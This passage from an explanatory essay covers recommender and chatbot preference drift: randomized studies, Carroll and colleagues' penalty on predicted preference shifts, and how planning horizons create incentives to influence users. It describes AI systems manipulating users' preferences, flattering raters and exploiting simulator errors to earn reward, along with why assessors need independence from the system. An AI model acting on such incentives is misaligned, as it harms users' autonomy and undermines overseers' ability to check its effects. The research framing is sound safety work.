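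When researchers randomly assign users to one of two algorithms, they can estimate the effect as the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. If the groups are large enough, chance spreads ages, moods and new jobs about evenly between them, so these cannot explain a difference. The method also works on live platforms, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest for better feed-ranking algorithms. A trained model can also predict drift before anyone uses a system, but researchers still have to check its predictions against real people.

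Researchers can also randomly assign people to switch an existing algorithm on or off. This is often easier, because some platforms let users change the setting themselves. But the participants already have a history with the platform. Someone who switches off an algorithm after five years keeps the habits she formed in those years, and comparing her with people who leave it on won't reveal them.

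Researchers can use bots in place of people to measure what a recommender does. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right content. For each user, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation in the sidebar. The bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those in the user's history, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

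Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. However, their method takes those preferences as given. The users had been on YouTube before the study, and if YouTube's recommendations had helped form a taste for far-right videos, that taste would be counted as the user's own. The study also relies on bots, whose tastes can't change. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations had practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. This measures how fast YouTube updates its estimate of a user's preferences, which may change much faster than the preferences themselves.

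The fourth design is to ask people the same questions about the same imagined choices at intervals, so that changes in what the system offers can't directly explain changes in the answers. *Constructive Alignment* likewise suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed context when their preferences can't be observed directly. But ordinary life also changes the answers. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences they thought it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because participants picked the six themselves, this rate doesn't apply to preferences in general, but such changes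 are still common enough to mislead anyone who tests a chatbot by questioning its users before and after they use it.

Talking with a chatbot can affect people regardless of which feature researchers are testing. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalized chatbots over repeated sessions and found that, over time, people in every condition considered their chatbot more useful and felt closer to it. Without the other conditions, researchers could have mistaken these changes for effects of personalization.

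Results also depend on how the question is asked. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of 530 people agreed that instructions they had written for an AI model about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. But they could see the old instructions, and approving an earlier answer is easier than giving the same one from scratch. In their three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues first asked people about AI chatbots in general and later about the chatbot each person was using. They left the first answer out of one analysis because the two questions measured different things.

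### Slanted videos for 23 minutes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a set of four randomized experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then returned about a week later and watched a video on the same issue. The site then recommended four videos, and four more after each choice, until participants had watched up to five in total. Some participants got slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side. The rest got two from each side. The average viewing time was 23 minutes. Everyone then answered the policy questions again, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from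 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slant raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. Attitudes hardly moved, though someone with only the viewing records might have concluded that both groups were becoming more partisan. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16 per cent of people moving one step on every five-point question.

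The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommenders lead people to more and more extreme material. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates' opinions did shift modestly depending on which side the videos took, so the questions could detect a change.

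Twenty-three minutes is long for persuasion research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But people use real platforms for years, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups who are especially easy to influence. The site was also a weak example of an adaptive system because it reacted only to the last video and learned nothing else about the viewer.

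### Seven weeks on X

The feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues lasted much longer and took place on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to stay on an assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the study, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

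The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For the four political attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift towards conservative views or, on Ukraine, towards the Kremlin's position.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
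| War in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25 per cent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

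The experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether switching the algorithm off would undo the shift, because nobody switched it on and then off again. Those who switched it off were a different group, who had been using it before the study began. Their opinions did not change, either because the algorithm had already changed them and the effect lasted, or because it had never affected them. People who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently from those who keep the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for personality.

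The accounts people followed provide better evidence that the effects last. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their original feeds. To test reversal directly, researchers would have to randomly switch some of these people back and question them again months later.

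During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, but the experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect among X users either.

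### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Political opinions are a poor guide to whether a system has changed what people want for themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 2,028 UK adults that came closer to measuring this. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the numbers inside a language model, to make the model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They multiplied the pattern by one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

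The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the five strengths, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each of 20 sessions. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment, such as whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

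At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

Attachment developed differently, with users of the relationship-seeking versions scoring about 6 points higher over the month on sadness at the end of the week's conversations. This sadness grew in all groups, and faster with warmer versions, but mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, after adjusting for their initial answers, users of the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no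 detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting more of it, and the two can diverge, as they do in addiction. In 23 per cent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, with wanting measured by sadness at the end of the week. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce this pattern in one additional person. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of +0.5, below the maximum, and the warmest version put some people off.

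A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session. In that group, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to interest in AI companionship a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between chatbot versions.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory was the only feature that let the chatbot adapt to each user, and it had little effect on most outcomes. The chatbot's warmth did change users, but warmth was a fixed setting. The trial therefore provides good evidence that the chatbot caused preference drift, but not that it did so by learning about its users.

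### Why brief and long studies can both be right

Small effects add up over time only if enough of each one lasts. Suppose one evening of slanted videos moved a viewer by 0.002 on Liu and colleagues' 0-to-1 index, far too little for their experiments to detect. If nothing wore off, 50 evenings would move her by 0.1. If a tenth of the accumulated shift wore off between evenings, the total could never exceed 0.002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.02. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring the effect of a single evening.

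Over several weeks, people also have time to change what they see online, as the X users did by following new accounts. Visitors to the imitation YouTube could not do this, which ruled out one of the main causes of lasting change on X.

The results on political attitudes conflict less than they seem to. Neither study found increased hostility between parties, and on X, opinions moved in one political direction rather than towards opposite extremes. The comparisons also differed, since Liu and colleagues compared two recommenders, while Gauthier and colleagues compared a recommender with a chronological feed. X's algorithm changed the whole mix of posts and showed far fewer from news organizations.

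Some preferences change quickly, so length isn't the whole explanation. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people were randomly assigned to spend five minutes talking about an emotional experience with either an AI or another person. Immediately afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect may have faded later. The participants had also learned something, since many found the AI more supportive than they had expected. People may have very little basis for their expectations about confiding in an AI, whereas their opinions about gun control rest on years of argument and party loyalty.

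Researchers therefore can't use effect sizes for political attitudes to estimate effects on tastes, habits or attachments. A feed can change how someone likes to spend her evenings without changing her views on the minimum wage. The shift in political attitudes on X also does not show that its algorithm changed what its users enjoy.

### What measurement would require in a personal world

To find out whether the system was changing Ruth, researchers would first need a comparison group. They could randomly assign some occupants to worlds that keep adapting and others to worlds with fixed settings, where cabinet joints always split at the same rate and friends always take about the same time to answer. A simple comparison needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one on X, 0.12,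 would require about 1,100 occupants per group, though adjusting for the answers they gave before entry would reduce that number.

If everyone will eventually have an adaptive world, researchers could instead randomize when adaptation starts and compare people who already have it with those still waiting. They should not rely on switching one occupant's adaptation on and off, because any effect that outlasts an "on" period would distort measurements in the next "off" period. A trial of this kind measures an average effect, so it could show that the system tends to draw people away from their crafts without showing that it did so to Ruth.

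The questionnaire would have to be fixed before anyone enters. It should describe a free afternoon, a workshop where one joint in twenty splits, and a good programme, then ask Ruth how she would divide her time. Asking whether she wants to spend tomorrow in her own workshop would not work, because her answer would depend on how frustrating the system has made it. If her answer to the hypothetical question changes over the years, the workshop's current settings are not the direct cause, although a long run of split joints may still have put her off. The questionnaire should ask separately what she enjoys and what she would miss, because the two diverged in the chatbot trial. Some questions should be about things her world no longer offers.

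A question can change its meaning even when its wording stays the same. If all of Ruth's friends answer within a minute, she may come to understand "a friend who is slow to reply" as one who takes five minutes. Using specific numbers in the question helps. Researchers could also keep some questions back for later years, so that the system cannot prepare her for them.

Finally, the assessor must be independent of the system. If the system conducts the interviews, it can schedule them for when Ruth is in a good mood. If it can read the answers and its reward depends on them, it has an incentive to influence them. The assessor should therefore choose the dates, speak to Ruth outside her world and keep the answers from the system. She may refuse to come out, and the occupants who have changed most may be the most likely to refuse, so the assessor must report how many people declined in each group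 rather than leave them out of the average.

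## Penalizing predicted shifts in preference

Trials detect drift only after it has happened to someone. A designer who could predict how a new recommender would change its users could reject it before release, or count the changes against it during training. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a model of users on records of what earlier recommenders showed them and what they chose.
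2. Use the model to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with "safe" ones, such as those the users started with.
4. Train the new recommender on simulated users, subtracting a penalty when it moves them away from the safe preferences.

The penalty applies to predicted changes in preference whether or not the system gains from them, so it can reduce side-effect drift as well as drift caused by an influence incentive. However, it relies on predictions about preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

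### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step, the recommender shows the user a set of items, called a slate, and she picks one. The method represents her preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she picks as a list of the same length, xₜ. The item's value to her is uₜ·xₜ, calculated like the comic boxing film's score. Carroll and colleagues treat this value as her engagement.

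To work back from choices to preferences, the method needs a choice model, which is a rule for how people with given preferences choose. The paper uses a standard one from economics, the conditional logit model:

P(she picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u·x)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like best. Suppose a slate is half drama and half sport, and a viewer values drama at 0.8 and sport at 0.2. She picks drama about 65 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 92 per cent if β is 4.

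The method must treat β as known, because choices alone can't reveal both β and the preferences. A viewer who picks drama over sport 65 per cent of the time may like it much more but choose erratically (a gap of 0.6 with β = 1), or like it only slightly more and choose consistently (a gap of 0.15 with β = 4). If she becomes more decisive while her tastes stay the same, a model that assumes a constant β will wrongly show a change in her tastes.

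With the choice model fixed, engineers can train a neural network on the records. The network takes in a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this into a probability for each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what users picked. Engineers therefore don't have to specify how preferences change, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans did so for their simulated voters.

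In each round of the simulation, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the program draws a choice at random using the predicted probabilities. The program then adds both the slate and the choice to the user's history for the next round. Averaging many simulated futures gives a forecast. A variant of the method uses a user's later choices to infer what she probably liked at the start, then simulates how she would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty needs this variant because it compares each user with how she would have developed under safe conditions.

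### Two kinds of safe preferences

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes that they trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define which changes are good. They reason that near the trusted changes, "things shouldn't go too bad".

The paper's cruder safe baseline is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other baseline is how her preferences would shift naturally. Ideally, this means how they would develop if she knew about all the available content and could take it all in without a recommender filtering it. No such user exists, so the paper substitutes a user who sees random slates of content.

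To measure the distance from a safe baseline, the method takes each item the user picks and subtracts its value under the safe preferences from its value under her current ones:

D = Σ (uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ)

If she now values a quiz show at 0.9 and would have valued it at 0.1 under the safe preferences, watching it adds 0.8 to the distance. The recommender maximizes expected engagement minus a weighted distance from each baseline. Collecting terms and rescaling turns this into the expected sum over all steps of

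uₜ·xₜ + a(u₀·xₜ) + b(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ·xₜ)

The term uₜ·xₜ is the item's value under her current preferences, u₀·xₜ is its value under her initial ones, and uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ·xₜ is its value under the preferences she would have developed with a random feed. The weights a and b set how much the last two terms count. The formula is a weighted sum of the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives compared earlier.

With equal weights, this objective would discourage converting Bob. Once he believes in conspiracy theories, each further one scores 100 by his current judgement and −100 by each of the two baselines, for a total of −100, while leaving him a non-believer scores 10 on all three, for a total of 30. But if the converted Bob valued conspiracy content at more than 230, converting him would score higher in the long run. A designer therefore has to limit how large the ratings can get.

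The distance counts only the items a user picks, so it does not measure how far her preferences have moved. A recommender could destroy her interest in sport without penalty if she spent her time on dramas, which she liked as much as ever. The distance can be negative when the items suit her safe preferences better than her current ones. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace it.

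### Preferences on a circle

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users started at around 130°. For a user at 130°, an item at 90° was worth cos 40° ≈ 0.77, and an item directly opposite, at 310°, was worth −1.

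The users' preferences changed by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. Each user expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and shifted slightly towards preferences that such slates would satisfy. Users' consistency (β) also varied around the circle, peaking at 80° (β = 1) and 270° (β = 4). The recommender gains more from consistent users. In the example of drama and sport, raising β from 1 to 4 raises the average value of the viewer's picks from 0.59 to 0.75, with the same slate and tastes. The recommender therefore had an incentive to move users towards 270°, far from where they began.

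The researchers simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 to train the user model and the rest to check it. In the first comparison, however, they let the recommenders learn directly from the simulated users and scored them using the true rules of preference change. They trained myopic recommenders and ones that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, with and without the penalty, and weighted the three terms equally.

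| Value of the chosen items under | Myopic | Myopic, penalized | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and concentrated users' preferences in one part of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less. Under a random feed, their preferences would have drifted the other way. An item that perfectly suits a user at 270° scores −0.77 for someone who started at 130°, which explains why reinforcement learning scored so low under users' initial preferences.

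The penalty raised the reinforcement-learning recommender's score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, and its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

The penalized recommender may also have favoured users' past preferences too much. Its items were worth 6.21 under users' initial preferences but only 5.28 under their current ones.

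### When the user model has to be learned

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true rules, so the researchers also tested the neural network trained on choices. It estimated users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules, even when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong. When the choice model was further off, the estimates got worse, but so did the network's predictions of choices, which a company could notice.

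They then trained recommenders entirely on users simulated by this network and scored the results twice, once with the true rules and once with the network's estimates.

| Value of the chosen items under | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
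| Preferences under a random feed | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked, and the estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly. But the unpenalized recommender's estimated score was more than twice its true score, while the penalized one's was nearly right. Most of the error came from the random-feed baseline. According to the estimates, users who had spent the same time with a random feed would have mildly liked the unpenalized recommender's items, when they would actually have disliked them. A designer using these estimates would choose the right recommender when comparing the two, but would approve both if the only requirement were a score above 7.

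The network's training data probably included too few examples of such recommenders. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a smoothness argument to support the general point that predictions about a new policy are more reliable the closer it is to the policies in the training data.

 

Carroll and colleagues deliberately collected much of their data with recommenders that resembled the random one, so the data included little from recommenders that pushed users hard in one direction.

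*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* points out that overestimating a policy's value is usually tolerable in this line of work, because the policy then goes to a live test that reveals its true value. With preference drift, the live test would itself change people's preferences, and a short test might miss the change.

### How much the simulation proves

The summed score combines the same terms, with the same weights, that the penalized recommender learned to maximize, so any competent training method should beat an unpenalized recommender on it. The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 therefore shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. A more independent test would use a measure that was not part of training, such as whether users endorse the changes on reflection.

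The simulated users were also built to be manipulable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this. Curmei and colleagues warn that a model whose users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real observations. The users on the circle moved some way in that direction, and they had to pick something. More broadly, *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) found that models of changing preferences in the research it reviewed lacked evidence that people's preferences change over such short periods.

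People also deliberately make choices that don't fit the choice model. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) used a custom-built music player to study how people adapt their behaviour to shape later recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said they did this in everyday life, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it. The conditional logit model would treat this as dislike. If these people later stopped doing this, the model would show a change in their tastes.

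No published study appears to have tested this penalty on real users. The nearest later work is by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, who penalized harm instead of drift. Their recommender never suggests harmful films, but users sometimes ignore it and find such films themselves. It maximizes P(click) − λP(harm), where λ is the penalty weight. If tastes are fixed, a constant fraction h of the films that users find for themselves is harmful, so P(harm) = h(1 − P(click)), and the objective becomes

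(1 + λh)P(click) − λh

If the model leaves out the effect of recommendations on tastes, the best policy is to maximize clicks whatever the value of λ, so the penalty has no effect. The penalty matters only when the model allows recommendations to change tastes, and with them h. In tests that started from real film ratings but simulated everything afterwards, policies that accounted for these changes scored up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives.

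Researchers can check user models against real behaviour more easily than against preferences. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real ones on measures such as clicks, items added to the cart and session length. It also tested simulated shoppers, on click rates alone, with two ranking policies that a shopping platform had already compared in a live experiment. The simulators' predictions of the difference in click rates ranged from 0.4 per cent of the true figure to more than double it, and the best prediction was 71 per cent of it. Preferences would be harder to predict accurately, and click logs could not show directly whether the predictions were right.

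### A random feed as a picture of natural change

A random feed influences people too. If 60 per cent of a service's catalogue is quiz shows, its random feed is mostly quiz shows, and repetition may make people fonder of them. The catalogue may reflect what earlier recommenders rewarded. In the simulation, items were spread evenly around the circle, so this problem did not arise.

Without a recommender, people search, ask friends and follow up what interests them. Someone curious about jazz may listen to little else for a month, while a random feed would give her only an occasional track. If the random feed is the baseline, a recommender that helped her learn to love jazz would look suspect.

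Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking, because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They concede that a recommender could then try to change the meta-preferences. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, which a single random feed for everyone would not account for.

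Research on robots' side effects shows how each type of baseline can backfire. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, placed a simulated agent in a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. When they penalized irreversible departures from the starting state, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. Penalizing drift from initial preferences can likewise cause lock-in, where the system keeps people's preferences from changing.

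In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counted as a departure. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, if a user would have stayed afraid of flying with a random feed, a recommender that had helped her get over that fear could gain by steering her back towards it.

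Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for a change only once. For preferences, a single penalty may be too small, because a shift that slightly increases engagement every day for years could easily outweigh it.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose Tom loves crime dramas but would gradually come to prefer documentaries if left to himself. His video service can push him towards quiz shows, which are plentiful and easy to enjoy, follow his interests as they change, or keep him on dramas and never show him a documentary. The table gives the average value of an evening under each plan, and the plan's score (current value plus *a* times initial value) for three values of the penalty weight *a*.

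| Plan | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Score, a = 0.2 | Score, a = 0.5 | Score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | −2 | **9.6** | 9 | 8 |
| Follow | 8 | 4 | 8.8 | **10** | 12 |
| Hold | 5 | 8 | 6.6 | 9 | **13** |

If the penalty's weight is below one third, the service turns Tom into a quiz-show fan. The service keeps his tastes as they are if the weight is above three quarters, so he never discovers documentaries, and his evenings are worth 5 to him instead of a possible 8. It follows his own changes in taste only when the weight is between these two values.

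Adding an accurate natural baseline helps a lot. Suppose that without the service, Tom would have come to value the documentaries at 8, the dramas at 5 and the quiz shows at −2. If both baselines have the same weight, the service now follows him at any weight between one eighth and 3. But if the model wrongly predicts that he would not have changed, perhaps because a random feed shows too few documentaries for his interest to develop, the range shrinks to between one sixth and three eighths. Equal weights of 1, as in the simulation on the circle, then lock him in.

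A designer doesn't know these numbers in advance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews penalties of this kind and notes that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. Engineers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does something useful, but this can skip the useful range. With initial preferences as the only baseline, lowering the weight in Tom's case from 1 to 0.3 takes the service from holding his preferences in place to pushing them. *Low impact agency* (2023) also describes the choice of weight as an open problem, even when the penalty itself is correct.

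Theory can at least suggest a minimum. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a recommender that earns reward when its suggestions match users' opinions. It pays penalties for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it, for extreme opinions, and for strong or frequent recommendations. If each of these has a single weight, the objective is well behaved when

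d + p > e² ÷ 4c

where d is the weight on moving opinions, p the weight on extreme ones, c the weight on strong recommendations and e the weight on engagement. Doubling the weight on engagement therefore quadruples the penalty needed for this guarantee. When the penalties are too weak, opinions can grow more extreme without limit, or there may be no best recommendation at all. The result assumes that the designer knows exactly how opinions change, and it gives no maximum weight that would prevent lock-in.

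### Predicting drift in a personal world

A random feed is possible because a feed is a selection from a catalogue. But to randomize Ruth's world, a designer would have to choose a range and a probability for every setting, such as how often joints split, how fast friends answer and whether she has friends at all. If joints split at a random rate between never and always, Ruth might well give up cabinetmaking, and the penalty would then treat that as natural.

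Doing nothing is no better as a baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be disastrous when a system has to keep acting, such as when driving a car on a motorway. It would also mean that Ruth's surroundings stopped responding to her, which would be strange and possibly cruel.

Fixed settings are more practical, but a comparison group living with them would show only how preferences change on average. If its members typically kept up their crafts for 20 years, a penalty based on that average would favor keeping Ruth in cabinetmaking even if she would have tired of it anyway. The preferences she recorded before she entered require no forecast, but if they were the only baseline for decades, the penalty would still favor what she wanted at 30 when she was 60.

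The choice model would also need to be more complicated. Choosing either of two videos takes a viewer about the same effort, but Ruth chooses between watching a programme and working on a cabinet whose difficulty the system controls. If more joints split and she watches more television, a model that ignores effort will show that she has come to prefer television. A model that includes effort needs an estimate of how much a split joint bothers her, and that may change too.

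Forecasting errors matter more over longer periods. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small mistakes in simulated users' responses can compound and mislead designers about long-term welfare. Suppose the system lowers Ruth's interest in cabinetmaking by 0.1 points a week on a 100-point scale, while the model predicts no change. After ten weeks the model is wrong by one point, which a questionnaire would probably miss. After ten years it is wrong by 52 points. Random weekly errors of the same size would mostly cancel out over those ten years, leaving a typical error of about two points.

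Training tends to produce errors that don't cancel out. A system that earns reward from simulated people can learn to exploit the simulation's errors, so it will favour ways of changing Ruth that the model fails to predict. Regular interviews by an independent assessor could correct the model's estimate of what she wants now, but not its estimate of what she would have wanted otherwise, because nobody can interview her as she would have been.

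The method is more believable when it compares settings over a short period. For example, before making joints split more often, the system could forecast Ruth's preferences for the next month under the old and new settings, and keep the old one if the forecasts differed much. In the simulation on the circle, the learned model ranked recommenders correctly even when its scores were far off. A month is also short enough to check the forecast for the chosen setting against her answers, though the method would still let through a drift of 0.1 points a week.

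## Removing the system's incentive to change preferences

A penalty on predicted drift is only as good as the predictions. Designers can instead choose an objective under which the system gains nothing by changing what people want. This doesn't require them to decide which preferences are good. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes removing the incentive to change preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. Without an incentive to preserve preferences, the system has no reason to stop a good argument from changing someone's mind, so this approach avoids one cause of lock-in.

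Engineers can remove the system's incentive to change preferences by making it ignore the future, or by letting it plan ahead while ignoring any benefit that comes from changed preferences.

### Counting only the present step

Suppose a video service could bore a viewer tonight with programmes that would make her easier to please next week. A myopic objective (discount factor γ = 0) counts only tonight's reward, and boring her would only lower that reward.

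The argument that myopic training removes this incentive assumes that the reward arrives before the influence takes effect. But a chatbot's answer can flatter a reader, or change her mind, before she rates it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that training a chatbot on ratings of single answers can be seen as myopic, yet it still rewards flattery.

### How the planning horizon affects influence

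A planning horizon is the number of steps whose rewards a system counts. Some researchers had recommended short horizons to prevent systems from influencing preferences. Others had found cases where even a one-step horizon gave a system an incentive to influence preferences, or where a longer horizon removed such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon.

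A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to talk someone out of a hobby, a system trained on episodes of 10 conversations can never succeed during training, so it can't learn that this works.

A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, was worthwhile only for a system that planned at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general theorem about a simplified, non-random model of a person with two possible sets of preferences. She starts with one set, switches to the other only if the system takes a particular action, and can never switch back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes her real-time rewards will switch her. This is because the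 system loses reward from the switch only once, while the gain grows with every further step. If switching her loses 50 points and then gains 0.1 points per step, the system breaks even after 500 steps. A feed that shows someone 100 posts a day would reach that point in five days.

The remaining effect favours longer horizons, because a system that looks further ahead can account for harms that a short-sighted one misses. In the paper's clickbait example, a site can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better immediate reaction but leaves the user disillusioned with the site's recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to anyone who isn't yet disillusioned, while one that always looks at least two steps ahead shows only news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report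 that its test succeeded.

The site gains nothing from the disillusionment, so it is side-effect drift. Yet every best one-step policy causes it, so the myopic objective has an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition. They chose a definition that covers side effects because they doubt that accidental drift is generally harmless.

Lengthening a service's horizon to get rid of clickbait may give it an incentive to influence users in other ways, such as encouraging addictive habits, which take longer to form. A longer horizon can also create an incentive to change someone and then remove it. In another of the paper's examples, changing a person takes two steps, and the system loses 10 points at each. It then earns 9 points, 8 points, 7 points and so on, falling by one at each step, whereas leaving her alone always earns 1. A system that plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead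 will change her, and one that plans fewer or more steps ahead will not. Cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create an incentive to change her.

### How selection can undo myopia

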